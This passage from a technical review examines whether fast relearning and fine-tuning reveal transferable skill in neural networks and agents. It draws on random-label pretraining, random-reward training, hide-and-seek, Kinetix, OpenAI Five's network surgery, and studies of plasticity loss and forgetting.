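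Real labels break this symmetry, because bright patches may be more common in pictures of airplanes than in pictures of frogs. But a patch of nine pixels gives very little information about the category, and Maennel and colleagues found nearly the same alignment with real labels.

The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights become along each component. In the paper's experiments, as the data's variation along a component increased, the size of the weights first rose and then fell. The paper suggests that components with more variation produce larger updates, but that training limits the very largest because they would overwhelm the others.

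To test whether alignment causes the speed-up, the researchers replaced the trained first-layer filters of a small network with random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance. The new filters held no information about any particular memorized image. A network that started with them learned as fast as one that kept the trained filters, within measurement error.

They then skipped the random labels and calculated initial filters for a network with three convolutional layers directly from the statistics of the images, one layer after another. These are the accuracies on real labels.

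| Layers set from image statistics | Training, 100 steps | Test, 100 steps | Training, 1,000 steps | Test, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 31% | 58% | 53% |
| First | 34% | 33% | 61% | 55% |
| First two | 38% | 37% | 67% | 56% |
| All three | 41% | 40% | 68% | 56% |

With all three layers set this way, the network performed as well as one with three layers copied from a network trained on random labels.

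The network did learn something transferable. Both sets of photographs have similar patch statistics, and learning them from the first set helped the network with the second. Overfitting and transferable learning can therefore coexist in one network. Its early layers hold something true about photographs in general, while its answers are purely memorized and would be worthless on any new image. Fast relearning is evidence about the early layers, but someone who asks whether the network overfitted usually wants to know about its answers.

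### Why memorizing sometimes slows learning

Most of the units in these networks are ReLUs, which output zero when their total input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every image, it contributes nothing, and training can't change its weights because no error signal passes through it.

In the configuration where pretraining slowed learning, many units became inactive in this way. The later layers had specialised in the memorised images, so when Maennel and colleagues switched to new images, activity in those layers dropped at once and never fully recovered. The network then had to learn the new task with fewer working units than a new network has. In the configuration where pretraining helped, far more units stayed active.

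A wider network has more spare units for learning a new task. In a smaller network whose dense layer had 64 units, pretraining on random labels slowed later learning, and widening that layer to 1,024 units reduced the slowdown. How quickly a network relearns can therefore depend on its width, even if the earlier training taught it nothing about the categories.

An agent can similarly overfit if it trains heavily on its early data. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a procedure in which an agent makes 100,000 updates on its first 2,000 recorded steps, and links such overfitting to a loss of the ability to keep learning.

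### How much agents can memorize

Agents have no labels, but an experimenter can randomize their rewards instead. Zhang and colleagues did this in a pole-balancing experiment. They divided the pole's possible angles into three equal ranges and, with a probability between 0.1 and 1, multiplied the reward in each range by a random number from −1 to 1. The multipliers stayed the same whenever a seed came up again, so an agent could memorize them, and agents with a single training seed learned the scrambled rewards.

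Pole balancing with supposedly meaningless rewards would make a poor control for a relearning test, because an agent can still learn to balance the pole from them. The normal task gives a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays up. As Zhang and colleagues note, any policy that finds a positive reward and collects as much of it as possible will also do well at the original task.

Another of their tasks is closer to random labels. The agent starts at the center of a covered picture of a handwritten digit, uncovers a small square with each move, and guesses which digit it is. When they randomized the labels of 10,000 pictures, the agent could still memorize the whole training set, but only with a larger network. It did not generalize to other pictures.

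A separate group, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), ran a similar test in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using mazes where agents must collect objects with positive rewards and avoid those with negative ones. In each training maze, they flipped the sign of each object's reward with probability p, and the flips stayed fixed for that maze. At p = 0.5, an object's appearance does not predict the sign of its reward, so agents can only reach a high training score by memorizing. With small sets of training mazes, agents still came close to the maximum score. With 10,000 mazes of the hardest type, they fell short of the maximum but scored well above an untrained agent, whose expected score is below zero.

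Neither group retrained its agents on a new task and timed them, so applying the random-label result to agents is an inference that calls for caution. The symmetry proof assumes that the inputs don't depend on the network's weights, but an agent's weights determine what it does and therefore what it sees. An agent can also learn faster because its existing behaviour leads it to more rewards, as the *Freeway* agents' probable habit of going up did. A classifier can't gain speed this way because it receives the same images whatever it predicts.

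### Pretraining agents on noise

The closest experiments come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of other agents instead of acting. Earlier researchers had found that one such method, Decision Transformer, controlled simulated walking robots better if its network first trained on Wikipedia text. They conjectured that the rich structure of language was responsible. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a test that replaced the text with meaningless sequences. In one version, each symbol depended on the previous one through randomly chosen probabilities, and in another, every symbol was drawn independently at random. These are the average final scores over 12 sets of recordings, with 20 runs on each.

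| First training | Average final score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia text | 69.9 |
| Independent noise | 71.3 |
| Random symbol chain | 73.6 |

Both kinds of sequence helped more than Wikipedia did, although neither could teach anything about language or walking. The Wikipedia network's advantage over a new network is therefore no reason to think that it carried over knowledge from language. The network pretrained on the random chain also pulled ahead quickly, even when the researchers included its 20,000 pretraining updates in its training total. They doubt that it transferred any useful features and suspect that the pretraining made later optimization smoother.

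The same paper also tested conservative Q-learning, an offline method related to the Q-learning methods behind the Atari agents. Pretraining on random data raised its average score from 78.0 to 84.9. The pretrained networks overtook new ones only after about 400,000 updates, so pretraining improved the final score but did not speed up early learning.

Pretraining doesn't always help an agent, even when the data are relevant. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) compares agents that started with the same policy but estimated values with either a pretrained or a randomly initialised network. Across six tasks, the pretrained network gave little or no improvement and sometimes made learning worse. Where it sped up early learning, the advantage later disappeared. The generic speed-up seems to vary with the method and with which part of the agent is pretrained,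 so an experimenter has to measure it in each case.

### Random rewards in the second stage

An experimenter can also randomize the rewards in later training. If the model still improves, the rewards can't have taught it which answers are right. Researchers have tried this with language models that already had extensive training. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Without the random-reward result, someone might credit the correct rewards with the entire 29.1-point gain.

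The effect of random rewards depends on the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports a replication in which they clearly helped the Qwen model but did little for a Llama model, or harmed it. Researchers still disagree about why. Qwen may have already seen the test problems, or the training method may amplify whatever the model already tends to do.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how much the starting model matters by keeping the second stage of training fixed. They used two versions of the language model OLMo-2, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after training on more carefully selected data had begun. Both versions then trained on the same written answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later version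 gained 13.7. The difference must come from what was already in the weights, but individual runs varied widely, so a single run would be a poor test.

### Adding a control to a relearning test

These results suggest that a relearning test needs to compare the trained agent with both an agent learning from scratch and a pretrained control agent. The control agent should have the same network as the trained agent and the same amount of earlier training on similar observations, but that training must not be able to teach the skill being tested.

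Suppose a new agent needs 10 million steps to reach a threshold in the modified environment, the trained agent needs 5 million and the control agent needs 6 million. The trained agent is twice as fast as the new one. But meaningless training saved the control agent 4 million steps, and training in the real environment saved only 1 million more. If the control agent had also needed 10 million steps, generic effects of pretraining could not explain the trained agent's speed.

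The control can't replace the from-scratch baseline, because control pretraining may leave some units inactive and make the agent learn more slowly than a new one. If the control agent needed 15 million steps and the trained agent needed 11 million, no fewer than a new agent, the trained agent would learn faster than its control without having a head start.

A suitable control depends on the skill being tested. In the maze task, random reward signs prevent an agent from learning which objects are generally good, but it still has to navigate to objects. An agent trained on those mazes would therefore be a fair control for claims about recognizing objects but a poor one for claims about navigation. Before using a control agent, the experimenter should test it in the original environment with the true rewards to check that it has not learned the skill by accident, as the pole-balancing agents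 could.

Control pretraining also doesn't rule out some explanations for fast relearning. The lookup table in the corridor would beat a control trained on random rewards, because it holds correct values for the cells the experimenter kept. A *Freeway* agent with a habit of going up would probably beat such a control too. To rule these explanations out, the experimenter has to change the environment so that the old values and habits no longer help.

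## Hide-and-seek and Kinetix: fine-tuning speed as a test of skill

Giving an agent a new goal, instead of a variant of the game it already plays, can make its old values and habits much less useful. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek and then measured how quickly the agents learned other tasks in the same simulated world. They proposed this kind of fine-tuning as a way to find out which skills an agent has.

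### Six stages of strategy

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each step, the hiders earn 1 point if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 point if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of each game, so the hiders have time to prepare. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but they earn no points for doing so.

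At first, the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts by moving boxes together and locking them. The seekers then learned to jump into the forts from ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. After 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort. This works because the simulator lets agents push themselves along even when off the ground, and a box moves with the agent holding it. In the sixth stage, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

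The game score is a poor measure of this progress because the two teams train against each other. A steady score could mean that both are improving or that neither is. Ratings against earlier versions would show improvement, but not whether it came from learning a new skill or refining an old one.

### Five tests with new goals

Baker and colleagues therefore designed five single-agent tests, which they called intelligence tests. Before each test, they randomly reset the final layer of both the network that chooses actions and the network that estimates future reward. This removes learned preferences among actions, which probably gave the *Freeway* agents their head start, so any head start here must come from the earlier layers.

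"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents that had no prior training and with agents trained by count-based exploration. The count-based agents earned a reward of 0.1 ÷ √N(s) for reaching a state s, where N(s) is the number of times that state had been reached, so less familiar states earned a larger reward. These agents had practiced moving around in the same simulator, but without an opponent.

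| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and Return | Find a box in one of six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential Lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Construction from Blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
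| Object Counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than count-based pretraining |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as a new agent, but slightly slower learning |

In Object Counting, the researchers froze the agent's weights and trained only a small classifier that read the agent's memory. The test therefore measures what information the memory already held, not relearning in the usual sense. In the other four tests, the agent's behavior could change.

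The differences were small, and most averages come from only three runs, but the Shelter Construction result is still surprising. The hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters for themselves, yet a new agent learned to build one around a cylinder slightly faster than they did.

### Features that carried over and skills that did not

Baker and colleagues conjecture that the agents reused features (useful ways of representing the world) but could not easily reuse their skills, because the skills were entangled and fine-tuning could not readily separate the useful parts. For example, a hider might have learned to gather boxes only when it saw signs that a game was about to start. The tests set the inputs for other hiders and for the preparation phase to zero, so such a skill might never be triggered.

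They did not test this conjecture directly, and the tests' design may have contributed to the result. The final layer turns features into actions, so resetting it destroys part of any skill while leaving most features intact. Repeating the tests with the old final layer would show how much skill the reset removed.

The researchers also tested agents from each of the six stages. In Lock and Return, scores rose with every stage, and agents from the last stage did 20% better than those from the first. In the two building tests, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did about as well as the others. These first-stage agents work like a pretrained control, because they had used the same body in the same simulator without learning to build. The head start in Construction from Blueprint is therefore poor evidence that building forts taught the agents a general skill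 of construction.

In Object Counting, the first-stage agents did much better than all the baselines, but later-stage agents lost this advantage. So agents can get much better at the game they train on while getting worse at a related task.

Comparing the count-based agents with one another gives more support for using fine-tuning to measure skill. Some had learned to handle objects better than others because the researchers had rewarded them only for new box positions, not for every new detail of the scene. These more skillful agents did better in three of the five tests. In Construction from Blueprint, they adapted better early on but may have failed more often later.

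### Kinetix: learning levels that new agents could not

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) trained their agent on much more varied tasks. Kinetix is a two-dimensional physics simulator whose levels consist of circles, polygons, motorized joints and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. Depending on the level, the agent might have to drive a car, walk on a robot's legs or play pinball.

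The agent trained for 5 billion steps on randomly generated levels. Many such levels are trivial or impossible, so the researchers favored those with high learnability,

p(1 − p)

where p is the agent's current success rate on the level. Learnability is zero if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and highest if it succeeds half the time. The researchers kept 74 handmade levels out of training. The agent could solve most of the small ones without further training, but fewer of the medium and large ones.

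They then fine-tuned the pretrained agent on each large handmade level separately and compared it with new agents trained only on that level. The fine-tuned agents usually did better. Two levels, Hopper-Hard and Walker-Hard, are versions of standard tasks in which a robot must hop or walk. The pretrained agent couldn't solve either level before fine-tuning but became competent at both afterward. New agents didn't learn to solve them consistently.

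On Thruster-Large-Obstacles, the fine-tuned agent learned more slowly than one trained from scratch. Matthews and colleagues don't identify the cause. On a medium-sized thruster level, the general agent's zero-shot score fell during pretraining. They suggest this may reflect a bias in the training levels. A similar bias could have left the agent with habits it had to unlearn on Thruster-Large-Obstacles, but they did not test this.

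The most striking case is Car-Ramp, where a car has to jump a gap. It must first drive away from the goal to gain speed, which lowers its reward. Agents trained from scratch never reached the goal in a billion steps. The pretrained agent had never seen the level but solved it about 5% of the time, and did so reliably after a small amount of fine-tuning. Matthews and colleagues stress that such cases are rare, occurring in only two of the 74 levels. The Car-Ramp result also comes from a single pretrained agent.

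The learnability formula helps explain the difference. Car-Ramp's learnability was 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the pretrained agent and zero for the new ones. As in *Freeway*, the pretrained agent had occasional successes to learn from, while the new agents received only the misleading reward for moving toward the goal.

### When a zero-shot test is too strict

These cases support the best argument for relearning tests, that an agent can fail zero-shot even though it has learned something transferable. If a task requires a long series of correct actions, an agent that gets all but one right may score the same as one that gets none right. Further training can reveal the difference, because the first agent has much less left to learn.

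An agent may also fail because it lacks a fact about the task that it had no way to know. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes an agent trained very broadly in XLand, a simulated 3D world where players move around and handle objects. In a task called Make Follow Easy, the agent has to get another player onto a particular floor. The other player's goal is to stay near the agent, so the agent only has to lead it there. But the agent can't see that goal and doesn't experiment to find out how the other player behaves. It failed zero-shot, then learned to succeed consistently with 30 minutes of fine-tuning.

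In such a task, an agent with excellent general skills and an overfitted agent would probably both fail at first. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so the failure provides almost no evidence of overfitting. Fine-tuning gives both agents the missing information through rewards, so a difference in their skills can appear. The regularized and ordinary *HERO* agents also had similar zero-shot scores but relearned very differently.

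The XLand researchers fine-tuned the same agent on a range of handmade tasks for 100 million steps each. They measured scores as a percentage of 900, an upper limit on the reward in any task. The broadly trained agent averaged 39% before fine-tuning and 77% after it, so its zero-shot scores greatly understated what it could soon do. Agents trained from scratch for the same number of steps averaged 9%. However, they earned no reward in most of the tasks, so part of the broadly trained agent's advantage may again have come from finding the first rewards.

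Zero-shot tests can also show what kind of skill an agent has. In another Kinetix experiment, Matthews and colleagues fixed the blue shape at the top of the level, out of reach, and checked whether the agent moved the green shape underneath it. The pretrained agent did this very well with a car and with a thruster-driven shape, less well with a snake-like one, and least well with randomly built machines. An agent acting at random did not tend to do this with any of them. This is direct evidence that the pretrained agent could steer unfamiliar machines toward a target, which fast learning alone would not show.

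### What the new tasks rule out

A stored solution can't explain the head starts in hide-and-seek, because the agents had never pursued the goals of the five tests. It is also an unlikely explanation in Kinetix. The random generator could in principle produce the handmade levels, but the agent in the main fine-tuning experiment had trained only on medium-sized levels, which have at most two joints. Large levels can have six, and the agent could not have seen any with more than two.

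Habits are harder to rule out as an explanation for fast fine-tuning. Baker and colleagues reset the layer that most directly encodes habits, but the Kinetix agent could already solve some held-out levels and presumably kept its action preferences when fine-tuning began. A tendency to move toward the target would help on many levels, since the goal is always for green to touch blue. It wouldn't help with the first part of Car-Ramp, where the car has to drive away from the target.

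In both projects, the test tasks had the same controls and physics as the training tasks. An agent that has learned how a joint responds to its motor can use that knowledge in other tasks with the same controls, but the knowledge may be useless in a world with different ones. Riding on boxes, a more extreme example, depends on an oddity of one simulator, so it might help an agent in another task there but nowhere else. To test whether a skill is more general, the experimenter would have to change the physics or the controls as well as the goal.

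The count-based agents help with this problem because they had also trained with the hide-and-seek simulator's controls and physics. The hide-and-seek agents did better than them in three tests, which suggests that the hide-and-seek agents had learned more than those controls and physics. But the two groups' training also differed in other ways, such as the researchers' removal of ramps from the count-based agents' training environment for four of the five tests. The main Kinetix and XLand comparisons used only new agents as a baseline, so they can't separate skill from familiarity with the simulator or from the generic speed-up that control pretraining measures.

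### Later tests of general agents

Later work also judges general agents by fine-tuning them. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) reports that agents pretrained on recordings of many Atari games learned closely related tasks much better than new agents did. The pretrained agents also beat a single-game DQN agent that had 16 times as much data. *Investigating Pre-Training Objectives for Generalization in Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares ways of pretraining on 50 Atari games by testing agents in environments that differ from those games to varying degrees. Pretraining that taught general features, such as how to identify objects, helped across varied environments, while pretraining that taught task-specific knowledge helped only in similar ones. This fits the conjecture that the hide-and-seek agents reused features more easily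 than skills.

In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a model to imitate human players in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. They kept one game out of the training data, then fine-tuned the model on 30 hours of that game and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same recordings. In a 3D action role-playing game, the fine-tuned model's relative improvement in success rate was 52% in combat and 25% in navigation, but only 5% in tasks that depended on rules specific to that game.

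Both networks learned from the same recordings, so the pretrained one could not have gained its advantage by finding rewards sooner. A generic benefit of pretraining would probably not have been ten times as large in combat as in the game-specific tasks. This difference between tasks is better evidence of transferable skill than a single average would be, although it comes from one game of a type common in the training videos. The comparison also measures success after a fixed amount of training, not learning speed.

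Some newer agents adapt without any change to their weights. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026), in *Vintix II*, trained an agent on hundreds of tasks to learn new ones from the experience it gathers as it acts. Familiar controls and physics could still explain this kind of adaptation, but effects of pretraining on later weight updates can't, because there are no later updates.

In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that very broad training can slow later improvement. Their agents moved around a grid and combined objects in the right order to make a goal object. The agents trained on ten sets of tasks, one after another, and the researchers varied the number of different tasks in each set.

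With 65,536 combinations of map and recipe structure per set, agents began each new set at about the success rate they had reached on the previous one. But they improved little, from 0.79 at the end of the third set to 0.81 at the end of the tenth. With 256 combinations per set, agents' success rate fell more at each change of set but rose overall, from 0.69 on the first set to 0.94 on the tenth. Seth and colleagues found the same general pattern in Kinetix.

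Over the nine later sets, the agents with the most varied training improved from 0.77 to 0.93 on the first set without practicing it again, so their slow improvement was not a sign of overfitting. They were still learning what the sets had in common, but less of what was particular to each new one. The agents with 256 combinations may have reached higher scores partly by fitting the details of a much smaller set of tasks. To tell whether they were also better learners, the researchers would have to fine-tune both kinds of agent on the same new tasks and then test them on others.

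## OpenAI Five: retraining after each game change, compared with a fresh start

OpenAI Five, a team of five agents for the video game *Dota 2*, relearned parts of its game many times within a single training run. The run began in June 2018 and lasted ten months, during which the game's publisher released new versions and OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the network. In April 2019 the agents beat the world champions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how the engineers kept the trained weights through more than twenty major changes, and compares the result with an agent trained again from random weights.

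### A game that kept changing

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 steps. At every step, an agent receives about 16,000 numbers describing the part of the game its team can see. Copies of one network control all five heroes on a team. By the end of the run, this network had about 159 million weights, most of them in a recurrent layer, which acts as a memory by passing information from one step to the next.

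The agents learned by playing against themselves, with an older version as the opponent in 20% of games. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method that adjusts the policy directly in small steps, using only recent games.

Valve, the publisher, released new versions of the game with new items and abilities and a different map. The engineers had begun with a simplified game and kept adding the parts they had left out. They also changed the network and its inputs as they learned what worked. Training a new agent to a high level took months, so they could not start again after every change. They began training on the last new version eight days before the championship match.

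### Surgery on the network

Their solution, which they call surgery, was to build a new network that behaved just like the old one and to continue training from there. Suppose one layer computes y = W₁x + B₁ from its input x, and the next layer computes z = W₂y + B₂. To add units to the first layer, the engineers put random numbers R and R′ in the new rows of W₁ and B₁, and zeros in the new columns of W₂:

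Ŵ₁ = [W₁ ; R],  B̂₁ = [B₁ ; R′],  Ŵ₂ = [W₂  0]

The new units produce random values, but the next layer multiplies them by zero, so z stays the same. Training can still make use of the new units because the gradient for each zero weight depends on the random output of the unit it multiplies. These weights soon take different values, and the units take on different roles. If the new entries in both layers were zero, these gradients would also be zero and the units would never become useful.

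The same method works for new inputs. When the engineers gave the agents three timers for events in the game, they initially set the weights on those inputs to zero, so the timers did not affect the agents' play until training changed those weights. They could not preserve the agents' behavior exactly when they doubled the recurrent layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, because that layer feeds its output back into itself. They gave its new weights small random values, at the largest scale that did not noticeably lower the agents' rating.

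### How much the agents had to relearn

OpenAI described this history as transfer learning when it announced the victory, and the evidence for transfer looks strong. The changes came every week or two, while an agent trained from scratch later needed about two months to reach the same level. Measured by time to threshold, the old weights repeatedly gave the agent a large head start.

Most of the surgeries, however, left nothing to relearn. If the new network chooses the same actions in the same game situations, its performance can't drop, even if the agent has overfitted by memorizing the game. Recovery is evidence about overfitting only if the game changed or the agents gained new actions.

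The run included three new versions of *Dota 2*. Berner and colleagues found that they could switch directly to a new version because the old policy played it well enough to adapt smoothly. An agent that depended on every detail of the old version could not have adapted this way. But a new version keeps most of the heroes, rules and map, as the modified corridor kept most of its cells, so an agent that had overfitted less severely might also have adapted.

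The engineers phased in other changes by raising the share of training games with the new feature from 0% to 100%. They adopted this method after letting the agents control "buyback", in which a player pays to revive a dead hero. The agents were worse at this decision than the handwritten script that had made it before. They adapted their whole strategy to games in which both teams misused buyback, and their skill dropped significantly. With phasing, the engineers could go back and try again more slowly whenever the rating fell. The smooth recoveries are therefore partly due to this procedure.

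The published surgeries are also a selection, because the list leaves out those that the engineers reverted when training failed. Berner and colleagues mention many unsuccessful attempts. OpenAI removed one hero, Lich, after a new version of the game changed his abilities significantly. It also spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes. The added heroes reached the level of roughly the top 5% of human players but improved too slowly to reach professional level in time, and the final agents played only 17. A game change that hurt all agents equally would not have lowered the rating either, because the rating came from games against other agents, which also had to play the new version.

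Games played without retraining are better evidence that OpenAI Five had not overfitted to its own style of play. It had trained only with copies of its own network as teammates, yet it could play alongside humans without further training. In four days of public matches it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, although that figure includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. These results show that it could handle unfamiliar teammates and opponents, but only in the version of the game it had trained on.

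### Rerun

After the run ended, Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, Rerun, from random weights in the final environment. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 20% of the 770 that OpenAI Five had used by the championship match. (One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations per second.) Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

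OpenAI Five recovered quickly after each change, but it levelled off below what a new agent could reach, like the retrained agent in the invented learning curves. The two runs differed in much more than their starting weights, so the old weights may not explain the whole gap.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019 | May 18 to July 12, 2019 |
| Time in the final game version | Last 17 days | All 55 days |
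| Recurrent layer | 2,048 units, later 4,096 | 4,096 units throughout |
| Average uses of each training sample | 0.8 to 2.7 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Training settings | Many experimental changes, some reverted | Changes to four settings, on a simplified schedule |

Some of these differences matter a great deal. In smaller experiments, Berner and colleagues found that using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning. They also repeatedly changed OpenAI Five's learning rate in search of a last-minute improvement before an August 2018 tournament, where the agents lost both of their games. They applied the lessons of such mistakes when they trained Rerun.

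The 20% figure counts only the computing for weight updates, which was about 30% of the cost. It also does not compare relearning with starting afresh, because most of OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days went into older versions of the game. A fairer experiment would continue training a copy of OpenAI Five for two months in the final environment, with Rerun's settings, and then compare it with Rerun.

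The old weights did carry some harmful leftovers. Early in the run, the engineers tried varying how much each agent's reward depended on its team's results compared with its own, and gave the network 128 extra numbers to represent this. They soon dropped the idea, but surgery could not easily remove parts of a network, so the numbers stayed. Much later, a team member discovered that agents with all 128 set to zero won about 55% of games against the unchanged version. Months of training had not produced this improvement, possibly because it hardly changed the reward that the agents trained on, which included points for things like collecting resources as well as for winning.

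The order of changes could also help. Rerun had access from the start to Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that an enemy can then take. As Rerun's agents began to use the item, their skill declined, and Rerun kept improving only when the team banned it. OpenAI Five had first encountered the Rapier late in training and had no such trouble. A long training history can therefore leave an agent better prepared for one part of a game and worse at another.

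### Losing the ability to learn

An experiment that isolates the effect of old weights has to keep everything else the same. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) did this with an image classifier in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They started with five categories from the CIFAR-100 dataset and added five more at a time until the network had all 100. They compared a network that kept its weights throughout, called a warm start, with a new network trained from scratch on the same categories at each stage. Both had access to all the images so far, so forgetting old categories was not the problem.

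At first, the warm-started network was more accurate than the new one. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Overfitting in the usual sense probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers began each stage from the version of the network that had done best on separate validation images. The network had lost plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data.

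In a second experiment, networks learned thousands of tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of ImageNet picture apart. The tasks did not get harder, so any fall in test accuracy had to come from the network. Accuracy reached up to 88% on early tasks. With well-chosen settings, performance improved for a while and then fell, and by the 2,000th task it was close to or below that of a simple linear model. Whether old weights seemed to help or hurt therefore depended on how many tasks the experiment ran for.

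The study's reinforcement learning experiments used PPO, the same method as OpenAI Five. A simulated four-legged robot had to walk forward while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. Standard PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. Even with constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the robot was failing in every episode. An agent can therefore lose plasticity by training for a long time, even if its environment doesn't change.

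Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity:

- More units had become inactive, as in some of the networks that memorized random labels. In a long series of digit-recognition tasks, up to 25% of units died.
- The weights had grown. Moderately larger weights can speed up learning, but very large ones can make the training error steep in some directions and flat in others. A step small enough for the steep directions is then too small to make progress in the flat ones.
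- The units' outputs had become similar, so the layer contained less distinct information for a new task to build on.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a few of the least-used units. In one layer of 512 units, it replaced about one unit every 200 updates. Each new unit starts with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, as in OpenAI's surgery, so it doesn't disturb what the network already does. With continual backpropagation, the classifier no longer fell behind a new network, and the walking robot kept improving for all 50 million steps. L2 regularization also helped in many cases. Dropout worsened the loss of plasticity, although Farebrother and colleagues had found that dropout and L2 regularization together sped up relearning in Atari games. Their agents retrained only once, but a method that helped them may still do harm over hundreds of changes.

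It is unclear how far this explains OpenAI Five's lower final level. The run was long and used PPO, but the agents had not stopped learning. According to OpenAI, the version that beat the world champions won 99.9% of its games against the version from August 2018.

Researchers also disagree about what causes plasticity loss. Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, linked it to changes in the curvature of the training error and found that it often occurs without the kind of inactive units described above. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) derives two causes mathematically and counters one of them, weakening gradients, by reweighting the training samples. *AltNet* (2025) points out that without a known cause, plasticity is hard to measure directly, so researchers judge it by performance. But if an agent relearns slowly in a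 relearning test, its score alone can't show whether it has learned the wrong things or has become bad at learning.

Agents can also fail to learn for reasons other than lost plasticity. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots while adding random noise to their observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, but in the noisiest and most difficult settings, the main problem was that the agents' value estimates became unstable. In easier settings, noise helped preserve plasticity.

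### Overfitting to early experience

An agent can also learn badly because it trained too much on its first experiences. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this the primacy bias. In their most extreme test, a simulated four-legged robot collected 100 steps of experience, and the researchers updated its network 100,000 times on those steps before letting it train normally. After almost a million more steps, the robot still had not recovered.

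The agent might have performed badly only because it had collected poor data, so they tested this too. They trained an agent with nine updates per step, which was enough to make it fail. Then they gave its recorded experience to a new agent with random weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The data was therefore good enough to learn the task from, but the old network could not do so. This is nearly the reverse of the *Freeway* result, in which the old weights probably helped by leading the agent to rewards.

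Nikishin and colleagues then tried resetting part or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer, with three learning methods. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results, and Atari and the robots use different scales.

| Method and tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
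| SAC, simulated robots | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The benefit grew with the number of updates per step. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance.

The speed of recovery after a reset is just as important for judging relearning tests. On one task where the primacy bias was not a problem, the SAC agent returned to its previous level within a few thousand steps after all its weights were reset to random values, because it still had its replay buffer of past experience. When the researchers also emptied the buffer regularly, it performed much worse. An agent can therefore relearn fast with nothing useful in its weights. If a trained agent keeps its buffer in a relearning test and the new agent starts with an empty one, the comparison measures the value of the stored experience as well as what the network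 has learned.

OpenAI Five is less likely to have had this problem, because PPO kept no long-term store of experience and used most samples only once or a few times. But agents that first train on a fixed set of recordings are at risk. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how such training makes a policy less able to adapt, and proposes training a fresh, partly frozen network to imitate the old policy before the new network learns from its own actions. The method aims to keep what the agent knows while discarding the weights that have become hard to change.

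### Useful skills that vanish during retraining

Plasticity loss makes an agent slow to learn new things, but a retrained agent can also be slow because it forgets old skills that it is about to need. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), using a simulated robot arm that had to complete four tasks in a row: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall. They started with an agent that could already do the last two.

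The agent could already do the last two of the four tasks, so it should have had only half as much to learn as a new agent. Yet with ordinary fine-tuning, its learning curve was almost indistinguishable from a new agent's. While it practiced the first two tasks, it never reached the last two, and the updates from that practice overwrote its ability to do the last two. When it reached them, it had to learn them again, and it arrived at a different solution.

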